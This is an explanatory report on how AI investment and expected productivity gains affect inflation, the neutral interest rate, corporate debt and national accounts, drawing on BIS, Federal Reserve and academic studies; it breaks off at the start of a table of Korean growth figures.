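In its 2024 annual report, the BIS used this model and judged the disinflationary version more likely, because earlier general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use, like electricity) had lowered inflation at first. That July, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion.

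The emphasis in the Bulletin is nearly the reverse. Aldasoro and colleagues write that canonical macroeconomic models suggest AI tends to be inflationary, because households spend more in anticipation of higher incomes. They cite no study for this, and they do not mention that two of them helped build a model in which AI can either raise or lower inflation. The change in emphasis is defensible, since by 2026 it was hard to argue that nobody anticipated gains from AI. Aldasoro and colleagues add that even if only investors anticipate the gains, higher share prices could raise consumption, which was also Greenspan's argument during the last boom.

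In the 2024 model without foresight, the central bank cuts interest rates first and raises them later. The Bulletin describes a sequence in which inflation rises before productivity gains bring it down, which would call for raising rates first and cutting them later.

The Bulletin identifies two developments that could weaken or even reverse the inflationary effect. One is that AI raises productivity by more than people expected. Suppose households plan for an extra half a percentage point of growth a year and get one and a half. They will have spent too little to match the extra supply, as in the case without foresight, so inflation falls. The size of the gains from AI therefore doesn't by itself determine whether they are inflationary, and even modest gains can be if people were counting on more.

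In the reverse case, progress disappoints. Households and firms spend more because they expect progress, then cut back when it is slower than they had hoped, even though productivity never falls. A central bank would first see an overheating economy and then a slump. Economists trace this theory of booms and busts to Arthur Pigou, who wrote about it in 1927.

The other development is that households save more because they fear for their jobs. A worker who thinks AI will make the country richer may still expect to become poorer. In the July 2024 brief, Aldasoro and colleagues add that if displaced workers lack the skills for the new jobs, they stay unemployed for longer, which weakens consumption and prolongs the disinflation. In a US household survey they cite, people with higher incomes or more education were more likely to expect to benefit from AI. These people tend to spend a smaller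 share of any extra income, so their optimism adds less to demand than the same optimism would among poorer households.

Precautionary saving would also lower r\*, because people who want a safety net will accept a lower return. The bond investor PIMCO thinks this may already be happening. Its *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* points to falls in long-term bond yields around the release of new AI models, and argues that AI could reduce r\* in the medium term even if it eventually speeds up growth. This evidence is indirect, because yields also reflect expected inflation, government borrowing and investors' appetite for risk. PIMCO also has a commercial interest in bonds.

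### Does inflation rise after good news about productivity?

The claim that anticipated gains are inflationary can be tested, because people have had good news about future productivity before. Nobody records when such news arrives, so Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, inferred the timing from quarterly US data for 1960 to 2007. They used a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that corrects for how hard firms work their staff and machines, and looked for the shock that best predicted changes in TFP over the next ten years but was unrelated to any surprise in current TFP. Data on consumption, share prices, inflation and consumer confidence helped them identify this shock, since all four respond to what people expect.

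In the simplest version of the analysis, consumption rose by about 0.2% immediately after a typical piece of good news. Productivity was slightly more than 0.2% higher about five years later. Share prices also rose. Real interest rates appeared to rise too, which fits the formula for r\*, although the estimate was not statistically significant. Hours worked, investment and output all dipped before recovering. Inflation fell by a statistically significant amount.

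Households spent more before productivity improved, as in the inflationary story, but contrary to that story, the extra spending did not push up prices.

Barsky, Basu and Lee (2014), in *Whither News Shocks?*, checked this by defining news differently, as a revision to the best forecast of productivity at a fixed date, usually five years ahead. Inflation fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and in a typical version stayed lower for ten quarters or more. This was one of their most robust results, firmer than any of their findings on output or investment.

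They explain the fall by the way firms set prices. A firm that changes its prices only occasionally has to think about its costs over the whole period until the next change. In the New Keynesian model, the standard framework at central banks, this gives

$$\pi_t = \kappa \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta^{k}\, E_t\,[mc_{t+k}]$$

where

- $\pi_t$ is inflation today, measured from its normal rate;
- $mc_{t+k}$ is the inflation-adjusted cost of producing one more unit, $k$ quarters from now, relative to its normal level;
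- $E_t$ means that firms are forecasting with what they know today;
- $\beta$, slightly below 1, gives distant quarters less weight;
- $\kappa$ is larger when firms change prices more often.

News that AI will cut costs in two years lowers the later terms of the sum. Extra spending today raises the earlier ones, because firms have to pay for overtime and scarce workers. Whether inflation rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, and that depends heavily on wages. If real wages jump as soon as people feel richer, costs rise before productivity does, but if they respond slowly, expected costs fall and so does inflation. Barsky and colleagues added slow-moving real wages to an otherwise fairly standard model and largely reproduced the data. The outcome also depends on how well the central bank can follow r\*.

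The Bulletin's statement is therefore a reasonable description of the simplest models. Economists call the fall in inflation a "disinflation puzzle" because those models do not predict it. But in *News Shocks* (2009), an earlier version of their paper, Barsky and Sims argued that "sensibly modified" New Keynesian models do predict it.

The main challenge to this evidence concerns the productivity data. Bouakez and Kemoe (2023), in *News Shocks, Business Cycles, and the Disinflation Puzzle*, argue that measured TFP includes errors unrelated to technology. In a 2017 draft, they treated unexpected rises in measured TFP as improvements in technology, as earlier researchers had, and found that these seemed to raise inflation, with a peak after about ten quarters. They saw this as a symptom of the errors, since hardly any theory predicts that a sudden fall in production costs makes prices rise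 faster.

Bouakez and Kemoe therefore allowed for other influences on TFP, which explained nearly half of its unpredictable quarter-to-quarter movement. They also required that a surprise improvement in technology lower inflation. With these changes, inflation's response to news was mostly too small to distinguish from zero, both in the original data and in data extended to 2016. In the longer sample, output, hours and consumption all rose before productivity did, which looks much more like an AI boom than the dip that Barsky and Sims found. The inflation requirement may account for part of the weak inflation response, because it attributes disinflation to surprises by assumption and so could leave less of it for news to explain.

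None of these studies finds that good news about productivity reliably raises inflation. Their estimates range from a clear fall in inflation to roughly no effect, which weakens the argument that household foresight alone makes AI inflationary.

AI could be different, though. In the work by Barsky and colleagues, productivity started to rise markedly only a quarter or two after the news, so demand had little time to rise ahead of supply. AI's gains may take much longer to arrive. Investment typically fell at first after such news in the past, but it has surged in the AI boom. The past shocks were also much smaller than the gains forecasters expect from AI, and a change that adds a fraction of 1% to productivity may be a poor guide to one that adds 5% or 10%.

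### Automation that raises prices

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also find that AI is inflationary in the short run, but for a completely different reason. In their model, AI increases the share of tasks that firms can do with capital instead of workers. If capital does a share $J$ of the tasks, its owners receive a share $J$ of national income and workers receive the rest, so the real wage is

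$$w = (1 - J)\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

where $Y$ is output and $L$ is employment.

For example, if AI raises $J$ from 40% to 42% and output by 2%, the real wage has to fall by about 1.4% to keep everyone in work, because firms need less labour for each unit of output. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, and in this model money wages stay flat at full employment, so prices have to rise by about 1.4% to lower the real wage. If the central bank prevents this inflation, unemployment results. The economy could therefore have rapid productivity growth, a weak labour market and high inflation at the same time, which a central banker who remembered the 1990s would probably not expect.

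In the model, AI can also reduce consumption by shifting income from workers, who spend everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save much of their income. If the central bank does not respond, firms expect weak sales and cut investment, and the economy falls into a slump even though it could produce more than before. If the central bank maintains full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom. r\* then rises at first because firms invest heavily, but later falls because consumption is weak, possibly so far that the central bank would need a negative interest rate. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which would both reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

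They stress that they are not predicting a slump. Their inflation result depends on AI mostly replacing workers. If AI mainly made existing staff more productive, firms would not need a lower real wage to keep them, and the pressure on prices would be smaller or absent.

### Four scenarios for growth and r\*

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) combines these arguments about supply and demand in four long-run scenarios. Unlike the Bulletin, the annual report gives the BIS's own view, though not necessarily that of its member central banks. The scenarios come from an unpublished model by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, in which AI can take over a rising share of tasks. Workers and owners of capital are separate groups of households, and firms keep investing in automation only while they expect it to be profitable. The model starts from existing estimates of r\* and labour's share of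 national income. Rungcharoenkitkul then varies how far automation can go and how much innovation depends on consumer spending.

| Scenario | Growth | Labour's share of income | r\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at the historical trend of 2% a year | Falls less than in a demand bottleneck, if at all | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a constant margin | Falls less than in a demand bottleneck, if at all | Higher |
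| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below the historical trend | Falls considerably | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Higher |

The report shows r\* in 2040 for each scenario in a bar chart with a scale from zero to 2%, but doesn't print the values. It gives no single forecast and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

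Even the second scenario involves a permanent rise in trend growth of a kind that, according to the BIS, has not occurred since the Industrial Revolution. In the transformative scenario, AI improves itself and generates new ideas, so growth no longer depends on how quickly people come up with them. One counterargument is that essential tasks only people can do might hold back the whole economy, however fast other tasks improve.

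The demand bottleneck, the least familiar of the four, arises because automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to AI firms, which put much of it into more AI. Each firm gains by automating, but the workers it replaces have less to spend at other firms. Eventually the market is too small to justify automating the next task, so firms stop, and productivity stalls even though the technology could go further.

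In the medium term, inflationary pressure moves in the same direction as r\*. It is upward if expected productivity raises demand on balance, and downward if the bottleneck dominates. In three of the four scenarios, r\* rises at first. Even if a central bank in 2026 correctly detects that rise and raises its policy rate, it does not know whether r\* will stay high or later fall below its old level. That depends on things nobody can measure yet, such as how quickly competition will reduce AI firms' profit margins and how fast their equipment will become obsolete.

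Other researchers have tried to narrow the range over shorter periods. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point. Effects that small would be easy to miss among ordinary revisions to the data.

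Very fast growth might not raise r\* by much either. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, fitted a model to the scale of AI investment and found expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk around that figure. They assumed a $\sigma$ of 1, so the simple formula above implies that r\* would rise by about five percentage points if growth went from 2% to 7%. In their model, the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a point, presumably because people facing such an uncertain future will accept much lower returns in exchange for safety.

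## 2023 to 2026: how AI spending raises demand and prices

In most of these models, AI affects the economy through future productivity gains. But since 2023 technology companies have ordered enough chips, servers and buildings for the spending to show up in national accounts, and by mid-2026 it had added to the price of ordinary laptops.

### How large the build-out is

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres (including their computers) and on factories that make IT equipment has reached about 0.8% of GDP in the United States and over 1% in Australia. They single out these countries because the data there are unusually detailed.

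Part of the US figure is probably guesswork. Official statistics record the cost of building data centres but don't separate out the equipment inside them. *Financing the AI boom*, an earlier BIS Bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), therefore assumed that equipment costs three times as much as construction, an industry rule of thumb. On that basis, spending on data centres and IT factories came to about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025. It had added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth since 2022, though the true contribution is smaller because some of the equipment is imported.

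The same paper puts all US investment in IT, including ordinary office computers and software, at 5% of GDP, above the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000. In the 1990s most of the money came from firms that used computers, but now it comes from technology companies, so the boards of a few companies can speed up or stop much of the boom.

Those companies' accounts are more up to date than the national figures. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) of $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how their plans for 2026 grew over the year:

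| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). It is also more than 2% of US GDP, well above the Bulletin's 0.8%, partly because it includes data centres abroad and spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

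Some of the extra money pays for higher prices rather than more computing power. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, and Amazon gave the same reason for adding $20 billion to its plan, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. An economist would expect this when suppliers are near their limit, since additional orders then raise prices more than output.

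The Bulletin also reports that "industry participants" expect worldwide AI investment to grow from $500 billion to $3–4 trillion a year by 2030. It doesn't name them, though its chart sources include Goldman Sachs and the market-research firms Dell'Oro, Gartner and Omdia. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave investors the same range in August 2025, and it has an obvious interest in a high number. To reach that range, spending would have to grow by roughly 57% to 68% a year for four years.

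Other projections are lower but have been rising quickly. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) adds up the forecasts of nine "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest networks of data centres, and gets a total of $4.1 trillion for 2026 to 2030, or about $820 billion a year. By October 2026, Bloomberg's analysts expected a group of large and newer cloud companies to spend nearly $4.5 trillion in three years, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026). That is almost twice as much per year, although the two groups of companies differ somewhat.

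Contracts are firmer evidence of future spending than forecasts. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have disclosed commitments of more than $3 trillion for leases, construction, energy and equipment. Meta's share is over $800 billion, and slightly less than half of that is rent on data centres it has not yet moved into, payable over as long as 30 years. Companies can't easily back out of such contracts when interest rates rise. A higher policy rate might therefore restrain house-building and small firms long before it restrained data centres.

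AI investment raises total demand only if it doesn't crowd out other investment. Aldasoro and colleagues checked this with an IMF index of how ready each country was for AI in 2023. Business investment has since grown faster in the better-prepared countries, and their total investment, which includes housing and public works, is also higher as a share of GDP. This is some evidence against crowding out, but it isn't conclusive, because countries score higher on the index for digital infrastructure, skills and good regulation, which might attract investment even without AI.

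### From cash to debt

Until recently, the big technology companies paid for nearly everything out of their own profits and carried much less debt than other firms. As their investment outgrew their profits, they began to borrow more. The Bulletin reports that AI firms raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, increasing their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies from about 4% to 8%.

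The Bulletin takes these figures from the OECD, whose summary gives a narrower figure of $122 billion raised by the nine hyperscalers in 2025, nearly half of what technology companies issued worldwide. That implies about $250 billion for the whole technology sector, so the Bulletin's "AI firms" seem to include almost the entire sector.

Estimates for 2026 vary with what they cover, but all are much higher. Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg, reports nearly $368 billion of debt from cloud companies and data-centre developers by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), from late November, puts the total at $599 billion and also gives a separate Federal Reserve measure of over $680 billion that includes some securities sold only to large investors.

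Companies also borrow through private credit, in which specialised funds lend directly to firms and usually hold the loans until they are repaid. The Bulletin puts outstanding private loans to AI-related firms at $200 billion in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees extrapolate from forecasts of AI investment and expect the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. They say private credit appeals to firms because the lenders move fast and will tailor a loan to the risks of a half-built data centre.

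Some borrowing barely appears in company accounts. A separate entity may borrow to build a data centre and then lease it to a hyperscaler, which owes rent for decades but reports little debt. The BIS Quarterly Review article *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including these commitments, at just over $4 trillion.

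How companies fund their investment matters to a central bank. Suppose a company earns $100 billion, invests $60 billion and pays $40 billion to shareholders. It then decides to invest $100 billion.

- If it uses its own cash, it has to stop paying shareholders. Its suppliers receive $40 billion more and its shareholders $40 billion less. Shareholders would have saved most of that money, so total spending still goes up, but by less than $40 billion.
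- If it borrows, the suppliers get their $40 billion and the shareholders keep theirs. The company could even invest $150 billion, which its profits alone would never have allowed.

Borrowing to build a data centre adds little to total demand if the lenders would otherwise have financed something else, such as a block of flats. How often that happens depends largely on interest rates. When a central bank holds its policy rate steady, banks can meet the new demand for loans by expanding credit, and most of the borrowed investment adds to total demand. To prevent this, the central bank has to raise rates until other borrowers drop out, which means the neutral rate (r\*) has risen. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, made this argument in October 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, and said that central banks were starting to notice it.

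### How the boom could end

Borrowing also makes a later slump more likely. *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of the BIS's annual report, argues that companies may be overinvesting because they expect only a few of them to dominate AI. Each fears losing the race, so they all spend more than they would if they could agree to slow down.

The textbook version of such a contest shows how this works. Suppose $n$ firms compete for a market worth $V$, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The best choice for each is to spend

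$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^{2}}\,V$$

If four firms compete for a market worth $1 trillion, each spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion, and the industry gains $250 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $600 billion, the industry loses $150 billion, even though each firm spent sensibly given what it knew. With more firms, total spending approaches the full value of the market. The BIS similarly concludes from its own contest model that as competition drives up investment, the industry's net gain shrinks, and in bad scenarios it is negative.

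Financing ties could then spread the losses. The BIS describes "circular" deals in which a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer and the developer promises to buy the chip maker's products. If the developer's sales disappoint, the chip maker loses a customer and the value of its stake. Construction contractors have weaker finances than the hyperscalers and would suffer quickly if orders stopped. Lenders might then become wary of corporate borrowers in general, including small firms with no connection to AI.

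Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, the BIS economist behind the four scenarios for r\*, published a study of this kind of contest on 14 July. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reports that he ranks the AI build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history and concludes that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees were less worried in January, when they judged the risks moderate. AI investment, at about 1% of GDP, was half as large as the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom, and less than a fifth as large as Japan's property boom in the 1980s or Australia's mining boom. That comparison is now somewhat dated, since the four largest spenders have raised their budgets by over three-quarters since 2025. Even in January it offered limited reassurance, because GDP growth fell by more than one percentage point on average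 when past booms ended, and it fell furthest after the dot-com boom, which was small by this measure.

In January, they had also noticed that shareholders and private lenders disagreed about AI firms. Share prices only made sense if the firms earned enormous profits, yet private lenders charged them about the same as other borrowers (6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1). By October, some lenders had become more nervous. Wallstreetcn reports yields of up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for US data centres and a sharp rise in the cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default. But the four big companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

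The BIS adds that central banks could cause the bust themselves, because raising the policy rate to fight inflation might set off a sudden fall in share prices.

### Richer shareholders

Shareholders also add to demand by spending more as they get richer, which economists call the wealth effect. AI firms' share of the total value of the US stock market rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. For every $100 invested in other companies, investors held about $32 in AI firms in 2022 and $67 in 2025.

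The Bulletin says the gains have supported consumption, especially in the United States and less so in the euro area, but it doesn't estimate by how much. Economists commonly find that Americans spend two to five cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. AI firms gained well over $10 trillion in value over those three years, although foreigners own some of the shares and not all of the gain was due to AI. If American households gained a round $10 trillion, they would spend roughly $200–500 billion more a year, or about 0.6% to 1.6% of US GDP. Spread over several years, this would have added perhaps 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in demand, about as much as the building of data centres and chip factories. The range is wide, and the true figure could lie outside it.

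According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's meeting on 28–29 July 2026, some policymakers observed that stock-market gains were supporting consumption mainly among higher-income households, while inflation was straining people on low and moderate incomes. Average consumer spending can therefore look healthy while many households are cutting back.

Conversely, falling share prices reduce consumption. The BIS notes that the value of US households' shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, so a crash would probably reduce consumption more than past crashes did.

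### From chip orders to shop prices

AI spending raises consumer prices most clearly through memory chips. AI servers need a great deal of memory, and chip makers cannot build new factories in a few months. Phone and laptop makers buy from the same suppliers, so they have to outbid the big cloud companies or make do with less. The Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI*, published in July 2026, reports that a popular memory kit for home computers rose from about $110 to $415 in a year. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that memory now makes up 35% to 40% of cloud companies' AI investment, two to three times the historical level.

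Finished products contain many other parts, so their prices have risen much less. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Goldman's analysts expected computers and smartphones other than Apple's to cost about 10% more on average in 2026.

The second route is software, where companies have added AI features to their products and raised subscription prices at the same time. Lichtenberg reports increases of 30% for a personal Microsoft 365 plan, 45% for the accounting program QuickBooks and 50% for Adobe's photography plan. Goldman points out that the official index counts these increases entirely as inflation, with no allowance for the new features. If customers value the new features, true inflation is lower than measured inflation. Slifman and Corrado suspected the same kind of error in the price statistics for services in 1996. If customers would rather have kept the old product at the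 old price, the official figures are about right.

Electricity is the third. US consumer prices for power rose by nearly 7% in 2025, against overall inflation of 2.9%, according to Fortune (2026). Data centres are only one reason. In *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, Dallas Fed economists Kay, Kilian and Taylor tried to isolate their effect by modelling hourly wholesale electricity prices in 22 US grid regions with and without the new data centres. To estimate the effect on inflation, they assumed that wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill and electricity makes up 1.27% of consumer spending. A 10% rise in wholesale prices therefore raises bills by 5% and the overall price index by about 0.06%.

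In the researchers' more demanding scenarios, data centres add as much as 0.05 percentage points to annual US inflation in 2026 and as much as 0.13 points in 2030. Slow growth in solar and wind power could nearly double the 2030 figure. In the mildest scenario, the effect never exceeds about 0.04 points. Much of the uncertainty arises because developers apply to connect the same project to the grid in several places and then build only one. If they built everything they had applied for and ran it at full power, data centres would add one percentage point to inflation in 2030, but the researchers consider this highly implausible.

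Higher electricity bills hurt households but have little direct effect on core inflation, which excludes energy. They raise it indirectly when hospitals, restaurants and other businesses increase prices to cover their own higher bills.

Labour is scarce too, but only in certain trades. The Fed's July minutes mention notable pay rises for electricians, machinists and engineers in industries connected to the build-out. Average hourly pay across the economy rose by 3.5% in the year to June, less than in the year before. If AI demand were overheating the whole labour market, pay growth would be speeding up.

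### AI, tariffs and oil in the inflation figures

The best-known estimate of AI's total effect on inflation comes from Manuel Abecasis of Goldman Sachs. The Bulletin cites it when it says that inflationary effects may be emerging "albeit modestly". In May 2026, Abecasis estimated that over the previous year AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core personal consumption expenditures (PCE) inflation, the Fed's preferred measure of underlying inflation. He expected the same over the next twelve months. He put AI's effect on the other main measure, the core consumer price index, at only 0.1 points.

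His two figures differ largely because, as PIMCO explains, the items that AI makes more expensive have more weight in the PCE basket. Software and computer accessories account for about 1% of it, according to Star-Telegram, so a 30% rise in their prices would alone add 0.3 points to inflation. Their share is less than half as large in other advanced economies. Partly for this reason, Abecasis's colleague Megan Peters concluded in July that "AI-driven inflation is a U.S. story". She estimated that AI was adding 0.2 points to inflation in the United States at that time and would add 0.5 by the end of the year, compared with an average of about 0.1 in Canada, Australia, Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe.

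The Fed's staff agree that AI has raised prices but don't estimate by how much. At the July meeting, they attributed the rise in core goods inflation over the past year largely to tariffs and AI together. The two effects would be hard to separate precisely. An imported laptop may cost more because of the tariff, the memory inside it, or both, and the index records only the final price.

Core PCE inflation was 3.4% in May, 1.4 points above the Fed's 2% target. If Goldman's estimates of 0.2 to 0.3 points are right, AI's direct effect accounts for roughly a seventh to a fifth of the excess.

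Energy explains most of the swings in overall inflation but probably less of core inflation. In March, *Global Economic Impacts of the War in Iran* (Peters and Dong, 2026) estimated that oil at $80 a barrel would add 0.2 points to global inflation but less than 0.1 to core inflation. Oil then went much higher for a time, and the BIS warns that large energy shocks spread to other prices more than small ones do. US data fit the same pattern. Fed staff estimated that total inflation fell from 4.1% in May to 3.7% in June as energy prices rose more slowly, while core inflation edged down to 3.3%.

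The effect of tariffs on inflation is harder to estimate. In February, Goldman expected tariffs to contribute only 0.1 points to core inflation by the end of 2026, and core inflation to fall to 2.2%, according to Wallstreetcn's *The turning point of inflation in the United States has arrived* (2026). In June, core inflation was still more than a point above that forecast. Firms may have passed on the cost of tariffs slowly. The BIS estimates that the US companies most affected in 2025 absorbed about two-thirds of their cost increase through lower profits, and some may have raised prices later. But this explanation is a guess, and the war is another possible cause.

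Goldman's estimates for AI cover electronics, software and electricity. They don't include any general rise in prices caused by shareholders' extra spending, the wages of people who build data centres, or those workers' spending in shops and restaurants. AI's full effect could therefore be larger than 0.3 points. Fed policymakers disagreed in July about whether this general rise had begun.

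## How AI hardware trade distorts growth, income and price figures

Fed policymakers looking at the same statistics disagreed in July about whether AI was raising prices in general. Those statistics are harder to interpret than usual because much of the AI boom consists of imported equipment whose price is changing fast. A country can spend heavily on AI hardware without producing much more, and a country that sells the hardware can become much richer even if its output grows little.

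### A data centre in the national accounts

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

where

- $C$ is household consumption;
- $I$ is investment, including changes in stocks of unsold goods;
- $G$ is government spending on goods and services;
- $X$ is exports;
- $M$ is imports.

If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes servers that weren't made in the United States, not because imports harm the economy.

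The investment figure alone therefore overstates AI's contribution to growth. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimated this overstatement for 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They quote the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of that year to information-processing equipment and software. In the first quarter, technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised GDP growth before they subtracted technology imports, but only about 0.3 points afterwards. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the three quarters, consumer spending contributed about four times as much.

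The first-quarter figure is probably too low. US firms rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect, and purchases of foreign computers grew at an annual rate of 236%. Some of those computers may have sat in warehouses for months, in which case they would have counted as imports immediately but as technology investment only once installed. GDP is not affected, because it includes changes in inventories.

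American firms such as Nvidia design most AI chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and plants in Mexico and elsewhere build them into servers. Suppose $25 million of the $60 million price is the American designer's profit. Correct accounts would record that sum as an export of services, and GDP would rise by $65 million instead of $40 million. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may miss some of this income, and that statisticians may also misclassify some AI servers as supplies that a firm uses up rather than as long-lived equipment. Both errors would understate AI's contribution.

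### Final purchases and GDP

Federal Reserve staff reported at the July 2026 meeting that GDP growth seemed to have slowed in the second quarter, while real private domestic final purchases had picked up and were rising faster than GDP. These purchases consist of household consumption and private fixed investment, including imported goods. Exports and imports were both growing strongly, but imports faster, so net exports subtracted from GDP growth.

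The data centre above adds $100 million to final purchases but $40 million to GDP. GDP is the better measure for judging the output gap, because making a server in Taiwan uses no American workers or factories. A central bank that relied on final purchases would think the economy was closer to overheating than it was, and might set its policy rate too high.

Fed staff still have a good reason to watch final purchases, which they say often signal underlying momentum better than GDP does. Leaving out trade and inventories, which swing from quarter to quarter, removes a lot of noise. But that works best when the swings cancel out over time. If server imports keep rising for years, final purchases can outgrow production for years too. However, a central bank that looked only at GDP could be too relaxed about inflation, because American orders push up the world price of chips, and American households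 then pay more for laptops.

The accounting changes again once the data centre opens. If a household subscribes to a chatbot, the fee counts as consumption and adds to GDP. If a foreign company rents computing power, the rent is an export. But if an American car maker buys the same service, it is a business cost and adds to GDP only indirectly, if the car maker produces more or better cars as a result. Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on how sales divide between these groups and assume most go to final users.

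On that assumption, the boost to GDP could be large. They put the full cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, including its share of the building, at about $4.5 million. Cloud companies quoted $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it cost about $0.2 million. At those prices, a fully used data centre pays for itself within about a year, so GDP could keep growing strongly for a while even if construction slowed. However, these are list prices; large customers negotiate discounts, and rents would probably fall if supply caught up with demand.

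### How much of US trade is AI

Trade statistics have no category for AI. Besides chips, a data centre needs cooling equipment, transformers, network gear and copper, all of which have other uses. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to rate how relevant each of 18,364 product codes was to AI. The model rated 645 codes as highly relevant, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). Waugh got similar results when he varied the instructions and when he used a cruder method without a language model.

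AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026). Imports of these products had grown by 73% since 2023 and exports by 35%, while all other imports had grown by 3%. A simple accounting exercise suggests that without the boom, the US goods trade deficit would have been nearly $200 billion, or 16%, smaller. The wider deficit mostly reflects a surge in investment, though people often read a widening deficit as a sign of economic weakness.

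Waugh's figures are in dollars, so they don't separate higher prices from larger quantities. Some parts also cross the Mexican border several times as they are made into a server, and customs officials record their value each time. That inflates both imports and exports, though it affects the deficit less.

The study also helps separate AI's effect on prices from that of tariffs. AI-related goods faced an average tariff of 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods, mainly because of an exemption for consumer electronics. So if a laptop's price rose sharply, the cost of its memory is a more likely cause than the tariff.

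Aldasoro and colleagues split US export price indices into goods with high AI content and other goods. Over two years, prices rose markedly for the AI goods and stayed flat or fell for the rest. Exports of goods with high AI content also grew fastest in trade data from many countries. Quantities increased, but the researchers attribute much of the growth to higher prices.

That part can be large, as Korean data show. According to KDI's *Republic of Korea Economic Bulletin* (2026), Korea's goods exports in the second quarter of 2026 were worth about 57% more in dollars than a year earlier. The national accounts measure of export volume, which includes services as well as goods, rose by 9%.

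### Higher chip prices and national income

Real GDP measures how much a country produces, so statisticians value output at the prices of a fixed year. Real GDP is therefore a poor guide to income when export prices change a lot.

A hypothetical country produces goods and services worth 1,000, including chips worth 200 that it exports, and imports goods worth 200. If chip prices rise by 30% and nothing else changes, real GDP is still 1,000 because the country makes as many chips as before. But the chips now earn 260, so the country can buy 60 more in imports.

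The measure that captures this is real gross domestic income (GDI):

$$\text{real GDI} = \text{real GDP} + \left[\frac{P_x X - P_m M}{P} - (X - M)\right]$$

where

- $X$ and $M$ are the volumes of exports and imports, at the old prices;
- $P_x$ and $P_m$ are their price levels, which start at 1;
- $P$ is a price level that converts the trade balance into purchasing power, here the price of imports.

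The term in square brackets is the trading gain. In the example it is (260 − 200)/1 − 0 = 60, so real income rises by 6% while real GDP doesn't grow. Income rises because the terms of trade, which are export prices divided by import prices, improve.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in Korea in 2026. The table shows inflation-adjusted growth from the previous quarter. The figures come from KDI, Money Today's *Second-quarter growth rate at 0.6%... National income rises by 3.1%* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026).

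| Quarter | Real GDP | Real GDI | Private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
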